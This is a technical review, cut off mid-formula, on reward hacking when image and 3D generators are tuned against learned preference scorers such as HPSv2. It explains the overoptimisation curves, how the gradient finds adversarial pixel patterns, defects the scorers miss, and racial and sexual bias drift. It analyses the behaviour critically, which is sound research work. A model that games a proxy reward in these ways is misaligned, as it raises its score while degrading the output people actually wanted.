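# Reward hacking in text-to-image and text-to-3D generation: when scores rise and visual quality falls

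## Image generators, reward models and reward hacking

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Text-to-3D systems produce 3D objects, often using an image generator to judge how the object looks from different sides. Developers first train an image generator on a large collection of captioned pictures. Many then tune it against a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score meant to predict human preference. Tuning helps up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse. This failure, called reward hacking, can produce oversaturated colours, duplicated limbs and, in 3D objects, matter that floats in the air.

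### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both begin with a recipe for destroying images. Take a clean image x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

The time t sets the mixture of image and noise, from the intact image at t = 0 to almost pure noise at the maximum t. During training, the network receives the noisy image x_t, the time t and the caption, and learns to output ε̂, an estimate of the noise.

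An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because rearranging the formula gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t

The one-step prediction x̂_0 is the model's guess at the clean image from a single noisy one. Reward models are trained on clean images, not noisy ones, so a method that needs a score partway through generation has to score x̂_0, as *Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) does for 3D objects. Early in generation, x̂_0 is a poor substitute for a clean image. Any error in the predicted noise ε̂ is multiplied by σ_t/α_t, which is roughly 10 when α_t is 0.1. Even a perfect network can only return an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and that average tends to look blurred.

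Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts from pure noise, computes x̂_0 and ε̂, and mixes them again with slightly less noise, x_s = α_s x̂_0 + σ_s ε̂ for some earlier time s. It then repeats the computation and mixing from x_s. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives this rule, called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), as a first-order numerical solution of a differential equation. Very long steps hurt quality because the sampler moves in a straight line where the equation's true path bends.

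A flow model predicts a velocity instead of the noise. With the common choice α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, the velocity is ε − x_0, and the one-step prediction becomes x_t − t v̂, where v̂ is the predicted velocity. The rest is the same as for a model that predicts the noise.

### Guidance

Without guidance, an image generator follows its prompt loosely. An early remedy, classifier guidance, pushed each denoising step along the gradient of an image classifier. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked whether this improved the images or only fooled the metrics used to judge them. Adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to fool a classifier, are also built by following its gradient, and the metrics themselves relied on image classifiers. The same concern applies to every reward model.

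Their alternative needs no classifier. During training the caption is occasionally missing (a typical rate is one time in ten), so a single network learns to estimate noise both with the prompt y and without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(x_t) + γ [ε̂(x_t, y) − ε̂(x_t)]

Here γ is the guidance scale. At 0 the sampler does not use the prompt, at 1 it uses the ordinary conditional estimate, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond that estimate. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) says this extrapolation can improve adherence to the prompt "at the cost of diversity". Ho and Salimans write the weight as w = γ − 1, so a scale of 7.5 in one paper is 6.5 in another. In their toy example with three classes of points in a plane, stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and concentrated most of it in a small region. So the output of a generator sampled at a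 high guidance scale has already moved some way from the distribution it learned, before any reward model is used.

### Reward models and score distillation

These reward models learn from people's choices between two images for the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers image A to image B is modeled as 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the images' scores. Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities match the recorded choices. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 0.28 is meaningless without another score to compare it with. HPSv2, the reward model that comes up most often below, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a text match.

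Text-to-3D generation also uses score distillation, which optimises a 3D object so that its rendered views are likely under a pretrained image diffusion model. A reward model can score the same views.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to images. The proxy is the target reward, the model whose score the optimisation maximises. The true reward is what that model is meant to approximate, usually people's visual preferences.

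Skalse and colleagues also define a pair of rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal value, but the proxy includes only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

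An image generator is a stochastic policy, so probably every reward model that anyone has trained is hackable in this sense. The label therefore barely helps to tell a good reward model from a bad one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative because it covers every possible change of policy, including changes that a real training run might never make. For someone running an optimisation, it is more useful to know how far the run can go before the true reward starts to fall.

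*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review, distinguishes flaws in the reward signal from gaps in the environment, such as a simulator bug, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. In image generation, reward hacking comes almost entirely from flawed reward signals. 3D generation is less clear-cut because when the reward is computed only from rendered views, the object can be wrong in ways those views don't reveal.

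Three other things look like reward hacking and are not.

Random noise is one way a proxy can differ from the true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy then selects partly for favorable errors, and the expected gain in true reward is only Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(error)) of the gain in the proxy. With equal variances, that is half. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out this case and points out that the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy. For the true reward to fall, the error must depend on the content of the image or have much heavier tails.

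Overfitting to the training prompts is another. A generator that has overfitted scores well on the prompts it practised and poorly on fresh ones. One that has hacked its reward will often score well on fresh prompts too, because the fault lies in the judge, so testing on new prompts with the same reward model can miss the problem completely. (Gao and colleagues note that one can file overfitting under the same general law, with "score on a finite sample" as the proxy. That is fair, but the remedy differs: more prompts in one case, a different judge in the other.)

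A change in style can be judged as reward hacking only against a stated objective. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, lists image compressibility among the rewards that researchers have optimised. If the goal is small files, smooth, empty pictures are a success. Saturated colour may likewise be what a poster designer wanted. It is best to state the objective before looking at the images, because afterwards almost any result can pass as a style.

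### The curve from language models

The standard picture of reward hacking, in which a proxy reward climbs while the true reward rises and then falls, comes from research on language models. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this pattern precisely, but human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

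They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the language model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖p_ref), the average of log p(x)/p_ref(x) over samples x from the new distribution p, where p_ref is the starting distribution. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

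best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then checked it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held. That is better evidence than a good fit after the fact.

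They interpreted the constant a as mostly reflecting noise in the proxy, and b as reflecting the more damaging effect of optimised answers moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had smaller b. They compared only two sizes of language model, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so divergence is not a fair measure of the amount of optimisation across methods.

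The main weakness is that the gold model is itself a learned reward model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so it may miss some of the same flaws, which a human would notice. The same curve shape has nevertheless appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score, although a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

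*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the safe distance depends on the data used to train the proxy. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Raising K beyond about log M adds no gain and risks overoptimisation, and doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The experiments used only text, so the constants, or even the exact formulas, may not transfer to images.

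### Why a rare error takes over

The usual way to hold a generator near its starting point is to charge it for moving. The objective, which *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) writes down for text-to-image diffusion models, is to maximise

E[r(x)] − β KL(p‖p_ref)

the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference distribution p_ref, normally the generator before tuning. (Everything here is for one fixed prompt.) The objective has an exact solution:

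p∗(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute it back in. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(p‖p∗), and since a divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, the best choice is p = p∗.

So the ideal tuned generator weights each image's original probability by exp(r/β). Because of the exponential, small reward errors can cause large changes in probability. In a hypothetical generator, natural images have a total probability of 0.999 and all score 0.28, while defective images have a total probability of 0.001 and all score 0.33. The reward wrongly favors the defective images by 0.05, so the optimum multiplies their weight relative to natural images by exp(0.05/β).

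| β | Relative boost to defective images | Defective share | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 1 | 0.1% | 0.280 |
| 0.02 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.281 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 13% | 0.286 |
| 0.005 | 22,026 | 96% | 0.328 |

Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 turns an occasional fault into one that appears in almost all of the generator's output, yet the mean score shows its best improvement in the table. A reward model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on ordinary output can still ruin the generator, because accuracy on ordinary output is weak evidence of accuracy on the images that strong optimisation will select. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the general point that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has pathologically high values along even one dimension.

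The example does not show the early improvement in Gao and colleagues' curve, but adding a third kind of image reproduces it. Suppose 10 per cent of the original output, taken from the natural share, consists of attractive pictures that score 0.30. Their share rises to 23 per cent at β = 0.02 and 41 per cent at 0.01, where defects make up 8 per cent. At 0.005 it falls to 19 per cent, and defects make up 78 per cent. Moderate optimisation favours the attractive pictures, which the reward rates correctly, because they are far more common than defects in the original output, but stronger optimisation favours the defects because the reward wrongly scores them higher.

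The invented scores are plausible. Hong and colleagues print four hand-picked pairs, each with one clean image and one containing visible artifacts, and the flawed image has the higher HPS score in all four, by 0.0015 to 0.062. Across their full set of 202 pairs, the flawed image scored higher in 94. Real defects therefore do not all score high, unlike the invented ones, but the exponential has its effect even if only some do.

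Best-of-n sampling leads to the same error without any training. If someone draws 100 images from the two-kind generator and keeps the top scorer, that image is defective about 10 per cent of the time, rising to 63 per cent with 1,000 draws.

A small β therefore makes reward hacking more likely, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* also warns. What counts as small depends on the reward's scale, so a value of β that is safe for one reward model may not be safe for another. The formula is also an idealisation. Computing the divergence for a diffusion model's final images takes a lot of computation, so practical methods work with the whole denoising path or with an upper bound. Even with a perfect diffusion model, adding a reward gradient to each sampling step does not generally draw samples from p∗. Real optimisers also stop early, get stuck, or find only the high-scoring errors they can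 reach.

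## What HPSv2 and similar models score, and what they miss

The errors an optimisation run can exploit depend on which reward model it uses. On ordinary pictures, the common reward models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, but they are less reliable on the unusual pictures that optimisation tends to produce. Which pictures are unusual for a model depends on the images and human choices used to train it.

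### How HPSv2 computes a score

HPSv2 starts from CLIP, which has an image encoder that turns the picture into a list of 1,024 numbers and a text encoder that does the same for the prompt. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, so it is higher when they point in similar directions. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) retrained parts of a large CLIP model so that the cosine would reflect people's choices as well as the match with the prompt.

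Each training example contains a prompt p, two images and a record of which one the annotator preferred. The model scores each image x as

s(p, x) = Enc_text(p) · Enc_image(x) / τ

where τ is a learned constant called the temperature. The preference formula given earlier turns the two scores into a probability for each choice. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the preferred image, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, which is slightly less than one pass through the training data.

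For reporting, Wu and colleagues drop the temperature and multiply the cosine by 100. Stable Diffusion v1.4 averages 27.27 on their photo prompts. Many later papers leave out the factor of 100 and would print 0.2727. In the original benchmark the averages run only from about 23 to 28, so one point is a large gap. If τ is 0.01, which would match the factor of 100, a one-point gap means a predicted preference of 73 per cent. On the same assumption, the widest gap among the four pairs that Hong and colleagues print, 0.062 in favour of the flawed image, means the model is 99.8 per cent sure of the wrong answer. (Some papers use HPSv2.1, a later release, and its scores should not be set beside those of HPSv2.)

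The image encoder takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into 256 patches. Shrinking a generated image 1,024 pixels wide to that size removes about 95 per cent of its pixels, and a hand 60 pixels across ends up about 13 pixels across, narrower than one patch. This is probably one reason why the score doesn't reflect small defects.

### The choices behind it

The training and test data together contain 798,090 comparisons, but these are not all independent. For the training set, annotators ranked groups of four pictures, and each ranking yields six comparisons. The 645,090 training comparisons therefore come from 107,515 rankings, each by one person. The rest come from a test set of 400 groups, each ranked by ten people.

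Most prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection written by users of image generators, and the others were captions from COCO, a set of ordinary photographs. Users' prompts often repeat the same few style words. In DiffusionDB, 28.5 per cent of prompts mention the website ArtStation, and about 15 per cent name the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences. The training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2 and COCO. Pictures from five more generators appear only in the test set.

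The annotators for HPSv2's training data were 57 contractors without special training in art. They were instructed to judge pictures mainly by how they looked, and to consider which better matched the prompt only when two looked about equally good. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and annotators should prefer a clean picture of a cat with elf ears to a picture with severe structural faults, even though the ears are a mistake.

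HPSv2 predicts 83.3 per cent of the choices in the test set. Two annotators agree with each other 78.1 per cent of the time, and a single annotator agrees with the averaged ranking 85.0 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on this test set, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, because most of the settings they report differ by less than half a percentage point.

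The LAION aesthetic score, which is computed without the prompt, reaches 76.8 per cent on this test, so most of the choices in the data can be predicted from the images' appearance alone. A generator tuned on HPSv2 may be able to ignore parts of its prompt with little loss in score.

### The alternatives

| Reward model | Built on | Human judgements | Pictures judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP, image only | ratings of single pictures | photographs and early generated images |
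| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | Stable Diffusion output |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 choices by web-app users | four generators |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 comparisons, test set included | nine generators and COCO photographs |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | 16 generators and high-quality photographs |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL | a further 212,000 pairs | Qwen-Image |

ImageReward is built on BLIP, which, like CLIP, is a network trained on images and text, but ImageReward combines image and text features before it produces a score. Its annotators rated each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking it. PickScore was trained on the preferences of volunteers who typed their own prompts into a web application. These data reflect what users want, but they overrepresent some prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9 per cent of the records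 come from prompts that appear more than 50 times.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The network now outputs a normal distribution over each picture's score, with mean μ and spread σ. To compare two pictures, it averages the preference probability over both distributions. Where the annotation looks unreliable, the network can raise σ, which pulls the predicted probability towards one half and reduces the penalty for a wrong answer.

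For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had nine to 19 people judge each pair in the newly annotated part of the data, and trained only on pairs with more than 95 per cent confidence. This removes noise, but it also removes close calls, and an optimiser often has to compare pictures that are close. HPSv3 also draws on an older reward, the aesthetic score, which they used to choose high-quality photographs by keeping the top 10 per cent in each category. HPSv3 scores are on a different scale from those of the other models, with the generator Kolors averaging 10.55.

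### Newer generators and optimised images

A reward model learns whatever separated good from bad pictures in its training data. HPSv2's data pairs pictures from different sources, often of very different quality. On the test set, HPSv2 picks the human favourite 98.8 per cent of the time between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 67.5 per cent of the time between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which are closer in quality. Reinforcement learning usually compares several pictures from one generator, which are closer still. With a newer generator, every picture may already meet the criteria that the reward model learned.

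HPSv2 may also be less reliable on images optimised against CLIP. VQGAN+CLIP makes such images, adjusting a picture over hundreds of steps until CLIP scores it as a good match for the prompt. In Wu and colleagues' breakdown, HPSv2 matches human choices more often than the annotators match one another in all 36 pairings of image sources without VQGAN+CLIP, but less often in six of the nine pairings with it. When VQGAN+CLIP is paired with either of two other generators, HPSv2 matches human choices 51.5 per cent of the time, while the annotators agree 62 and 65 per cent of the time. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so pictures optimised against CLIP may keep some of their advantage when HPSv2 scores them. But one of those two generators, FuseDream, also optimises against CLIP, and there is no such dip when it is paired with anything else.

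*HPSv3++* (2026) argues that older reward models fail on newer and tuned generators. Its main evidence is the spread of scores among pictures for the same prompt, because a reward that scores them all alike gives an optimiser little signal. HPSv3's scores have a standard deviation of 3.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures were in its training data, and 2.79 on the newer Qwen-Image, whose pictures were not, with 500 groups for each generator. During a reinforcement-learning run, the spread fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

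I̶t is hard to read much into these figures.

According to the paper, pictures grow more alike during such a run, so even an accurate scoring model should give them more similar scores. The spread of HPSv3++'s scores widens over the run, from 1.23 to 2.67, but its developers trained it to do that, and a wider spread does not make its ranking of the pictures more accurate. The model takes the training step as an input, and when the developers raised only that input and kept the pictures fixed, the spread widened in 98.3 per cent of groups.

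The way the new data was built allows a better test, though the paper does not include it. For each prompt, annotators looked at six Qwen-Image pictures and picked the best and the worst, once for looks and once for faithfulness to the prompt. This gave about 164,000 pairs for looks and 145,000 for faithfulness. HPSv3 and a vision-language model then judged every pair, and the developers discarded a pair when both models disagreed with the human. That left about 117,000 pairs for looks and 95,000 for faithfulness.

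HPSv3 disagreed with the label on every discarded pair, because that was the reason for discarding it. On the remaining test pairs, HPSv3 matches the label about 75 per cent of the time for looks and 73 per cent for faithfulness. If the test pairs are typical and nothing else removed pairs, it matched about 53 per cent of the original labels for looks and 48 per cent for faithfulness, which is close to guessing. Either HPSv3 can barely rank Qwen-Image's pictures or the labels were very noisy. Noise alone would be a surprising explanation, since the best and worst of six pictures should be easy to tell apart.

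The filter is also a weakness of HPSv3++. Although some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, it removes cases where a person sees a fault that two models miss, and a reward model needs such examples to resist hacking. The reported test accuracies of 79.1 per cent for looks and 88.1 per cent for faithfulness come from the filtered data too.

A small user study gives HPSv3++ some independent support. Twelve annotators compared pictures for 100 prompts from two copies of Qwen-Image, one tuned on HPSv3++ and one on the other reward, and preferred the HPSv3++ copy 77.5 per cent of the time. The study left out the untuned Qwen-Image, so it cannot show that tuning improved either copy. The developers add that the visible differences shrink under milder tuning.

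### Clean pictures against defective ones

Hong and colleagues' 202 picture pairs isolate visible defects, which none of these accuracy figures do. People judged which picture in each pair was clean, and the table shows how often each reward model gave that picture the higher score, counting a tie as half.

| Model | Clean higher | Tie | Defective higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
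| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language model) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (Hong and colleagues' detector) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 of 202 pairs. Random guessing would average 101, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so HPS's result is one standard deviation above chance, a gap that often occurs by luck. The 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from 47 to 60 per cent, and it would have needed about 116 correct pairs to do better than chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The test therefore gives no good evidence that HPS detects these defects, but it doesn't prove that HPS can't detect them at all.

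The aesthetic score's accuracy is 2.4 standard deviations below chance, so the score may tend to be higher for the defective pictures. That evidence is weaker because nine models were tested, which makes one such result more likely to occur by luck. ImageReward's lead over chance is far too large to be luck, but it still scores the defective picture higher in almost a third of the pairs.

The object detector fails differently, in that it usually gives both pictures the same score. When the scores differ, it is right in 46 of 59 cases. During optimisation, a tied score does not penalise the defect, so any other reward being used can push the generator towards it.

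HPS's result seems odd, because the HPSv2 annotators were told to mark down distorted pictures. A plausible explanation is that distorted pictures in the training data usually came from weak generators and looked poor in other ways too, so the model could learn to recognise weak generators without learning to find defects. The choice of test pairs may also matter, but Hong and colleagues do not say which generators made the pictures or how they selected the pairs. If some of the defective pictures came from generators tuned to raise HPS scores, those pictures would already tend to score well on HPS, making the test harder for HPS than for the other scoring models.

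The detector's 0.80 needs a caution as well. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and its score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question automatically: a program collected the pictures that the current wording got wrong, generated revised wordings and kept those that best separated clean from defective pictures. For this they used about 200 labelled pictures, and they report no split between these and the 202 test pairs. The two sets may overlap, in which case 0.80 is too high. Since only the wording changed and not the network's weights, there was limited room to memorise the answers. A score for the original question would have shown how much the tuning contributed, but the paper does not give one. (Hong and colleagues went on to use the detector as a training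 reward.)

### The people in the pictures

A reward can also favour things that are not defects but that nobody asked for. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models change the people in generated images. Using three fast generators and several rewards, they kept each generator's weights fixed and adjusted only its starting noise for 100 steps to raise the reward. Their baseline was a reward that depends only on the amount of fine detail in the image.

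One experiment used prompts that included an occupation but not a race, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular apparent race, then optimised from that noise. The table shows the share of pictures that a classifier labelled White after optimisation.

| Reward | Started as Asian | Started as Black | Started as Latino |
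|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% |
| Fine-detail baseline | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% |

Under HPS, 99.1 per cent of the pictures that started as White stayed White. PickScore and the aesthetic score hardly differ from the baseline on average, so most of the change under those two may come simply from disturbing the noise.

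PickScore did worst on the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual. With prompts for full-body photographs, it raised that share by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave pictures of White people the highest scores, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". Scores for occupations tended to follow US employment, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs that mostly men hold. The pictures were not perfectly matched, since some also differed in earrings or background.

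The race classifier compares each picture's CLIP features with averages from a database of real portraits, so it could register a change in lighting or style as a change in race. HPS is also built on CLIP, but ImageReward is not and shows nearly as large a shift, so the classifier is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The study also used a standard weight for each reward without matching how much each one changed the images, so the ranking of the rewards is less certain than the shift itself.

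This problem is harder to spot than a duplicated limb because each picture can look good on its own. The change appears only when someone compares many pictures from before and after optimisation.

### Questions to ask before choosing

A good first check is the age of the reward model's training images, because its published accuracy is a poor guide if the newest generator in the data is much weaker than the one to be tuned. It also matters whether the pairs came from a single generator, as they will during tuning, and whether anyone removed pairs on which people disagreed with a model.

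Papers rarely list the defects a reward model ignores, so a small test is worth making. About 200 pairs of images, one clean and one defective, are enough to distinguish a model that is right 60 per cent of the time from chance, but a rate of 53 per cent would take about 2,000. The defective images should come from the generator to be tuned, but not from a run that already used the reward under test. They should show the faults that matter for the project, including the oversaturated colour that Hong and colleagues found after training on HPS. For a 3D project, the pairs should include objects whose views look fine individually but are inconsistent with each other, because none of these models was trained on sets of views.

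## Optimising an image generator against a reward

Developers apply a reward model to an image generator in three main ways. They can backpropagate the reward's gradient to update the generator's weights, train the generator to make high-scoring images more likely, or leave the weights unchanged and search for a high-scoring image for each prompt. Reward hacking can occur with all three methods, but they don't all lead to exploitation of the same errors in the reward model, and with some it happens much sooner.

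### Sending the gradient through the sampler

Each denoising step is a differentiable calculation, and so is a reward model such as HPSv2. The score is therefore a differentiable function of the generator's weights θ, and training can climb it directly:

θ ← θ + η (∂r/∂x_0)(∂x_0/∂θ)

Here η is the learning rate. The first factor gives the change in the pixels that would raise the score fastest, and the second gives how changing the weights changes the pixels.

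The second factor takes a lot of computation and memory to calculate, because the image depends on the weights through every denoising step and an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of all of them. ReFL and DRaFT, both from 2023, shorten this calculation. ReFL runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the clean image from there in one step, and updates the weights through only that prediction. DRaFT finishes the image but sends the gradient back through only the last K steps, where K can be as small as 1.

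This shortcut probably affects what the generator learns. In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) note that early steps settle the layout of a picture and late steps refine its detail. A gradient that passes only through late steps can change texture and colour much more easily than it can move an object or remove an extra arm.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a full recipe of this kind in *DiT-Air*, for an image generator built at Apple. After ordinary training and a short stage on 1,033 hand-picked images, they tuned all the generator's weights with the loss 1 − r, where r is the HPSv2 score on a scale from 0 to 1. The sampler took 50 steps, and the gradient stopped at step 25, so it presumably passed back from the finished image through the last 25 steps. The training prompts were the 2,000 on which the generator scored lowest. Training ran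 for 4,800 steps of 64 images each, so each prompt came up about 150 times.

This loss has no built-in stopping point. HPSv2 scores sit near 0.3, so the loss stays near 0.7 and can't realistically approach zero. Its slope with respect to the score is −1 everywhere, so training pushes as hard on a picture people already like as on a bad one. The choice of prompts adds another risk. A prompt can score low because the generator draws it badly or because HPSv2 scores that kind of picture too low, and in the second case training pushes the generator away from a correct answer.

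Even with the shortened gradient, Chen and colleagues found that HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images. They stopped training early in response, but they do not report how often the problem occurred or what stopping rule they used, so others cannot reproduce that step.

The run they kept seems to have helped. GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position, rose from 79.0 to 82.9, and T2I-CompBench, a similar test, rose from 55.3 to 59.5. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, worsened from 22.5 to 32.2. Chen and colleagues discount this because any fine-tuning on a narrower style shifts the distribution, and the stage on hand-picked images had already raised the FID from 13.0 to 22.5. That is reasonable, but it means the FID can't distinguish a change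 of style from damage. The other benchmarks are averages, so an occasional bad image with a high score would barely change them.

### Why the gradient finds adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs, mentioned earlier with classifier guidance, can differ from ordinary images by changes too small to see. Kim and Sim (2026) argue in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* that a generator trained on a reward's gradient learns to make such inputs.

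For a small change δ to an image x, the score changes by roughly the slope times the change:

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + ∇r(x) · δ

At HPSv2's input size, an image consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, three colour values for each pixel. If, for illustration, the score's slope with respect to each number is either 0.0001 or −0.0001, then moving every number by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score would add 150,528 × 0.0001/255, or about 0.059. A step of 1/255 is the smallest in an ordinary image file, and nobody could see the difference, but the gain nearly matches the largest error among the four flawed pairs that Hong and colleagues printed.

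A random change of the same size would alter the score by only about 0.00015, some 388 times less, because the gains and losses would mostly cancel. A network can therefore behave sensibly on every image it is shown, even if a small change to any of them could raise its score sharply. Following the gradient finds such a change immediately, whereas trying random changes almost never does.

The generator can't set each pixel freely, because the same weights have to serve all prompts. But it has billions of weights, and it could learn to add a faint texture that raises the score on most images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) shows examples in which generators tuned with ReFL and DRaFT produced over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise, which is roughly what one would expect if they had learned such a texture.

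Kim and Sim measure the danger as reward sharpness, the average drop in score from an image to the worst image within a small distance ρ:

S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], with ‖δ‖ < ρ

They approximate the worst neighbour by taking one step down the gradient. To first order, S is then ρ times the length of the gradient, so a region is sharp when small changes to the image change the score a lot.

To test the idea, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness and two held-out rewards during training. As sharpness rose, the held-out scores fell, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

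These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because two quantities that both drift during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other, and the held-out rewards only approximate human judgment. Kim and Sim provide better evidence by intervening. They replaced each image's gradient with one from a flattened version of the reward (discussed in a later section), and held-out scores improved across four training methods. But the HPSv2.1 score also improved, so part of the benefit may be that a smoother gradient is easier to follow. They also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they describe as too small for firm conclusions.

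### Rewarding the images that scored well

Policy gradients need only the score itself, so the reward can be a black box. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), from 2023, made this work for diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a random action. The sampler computes a mean and adds noise, which gives the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} a known probability density p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, y), where y is the prompt. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the expected reward J is

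∇J = E[ r(x_0, y) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ]

For a Gaussian step, ∇log p moves the mean towards the drawn sample, and the reward scales that move. The update doesn't use the reward model's gradient, so that gradient can't introduce an invisible pixel pattern. The generator has to produce a high-scoring image by chance before training can reinforce it.

HPSv2 scores are positive in practice, so on this formula every image would pull, good or bad. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward cures this. The expected gradient doesn't change, because probabilities always sum to one and E[∇log p] is therefore zero. The natural baseline is the average score, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of the updates steady when rewards use different scales. The result is the advantage:

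A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Methods differ in which images' scores they average. DDPO kept a running mean and standard deviation for each training prompt, which is practical for the few hundred prompts it used. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prompts and computed the mean and standard deviation over each training batch, which mixed many prompts. GRPO generates a group of images for the same prompt at once and compares their scores with one another, so it needs no record of past scores.

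GRPO came from language models, and flow models presented an obstacle. After the starting noise, a flow sampler involves no chance, so its steps have no probability density to differentiate. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, put noise back in. Flow-GRPO's version of the step is

dx = [v + (σ_t²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] dt + σ_t dw

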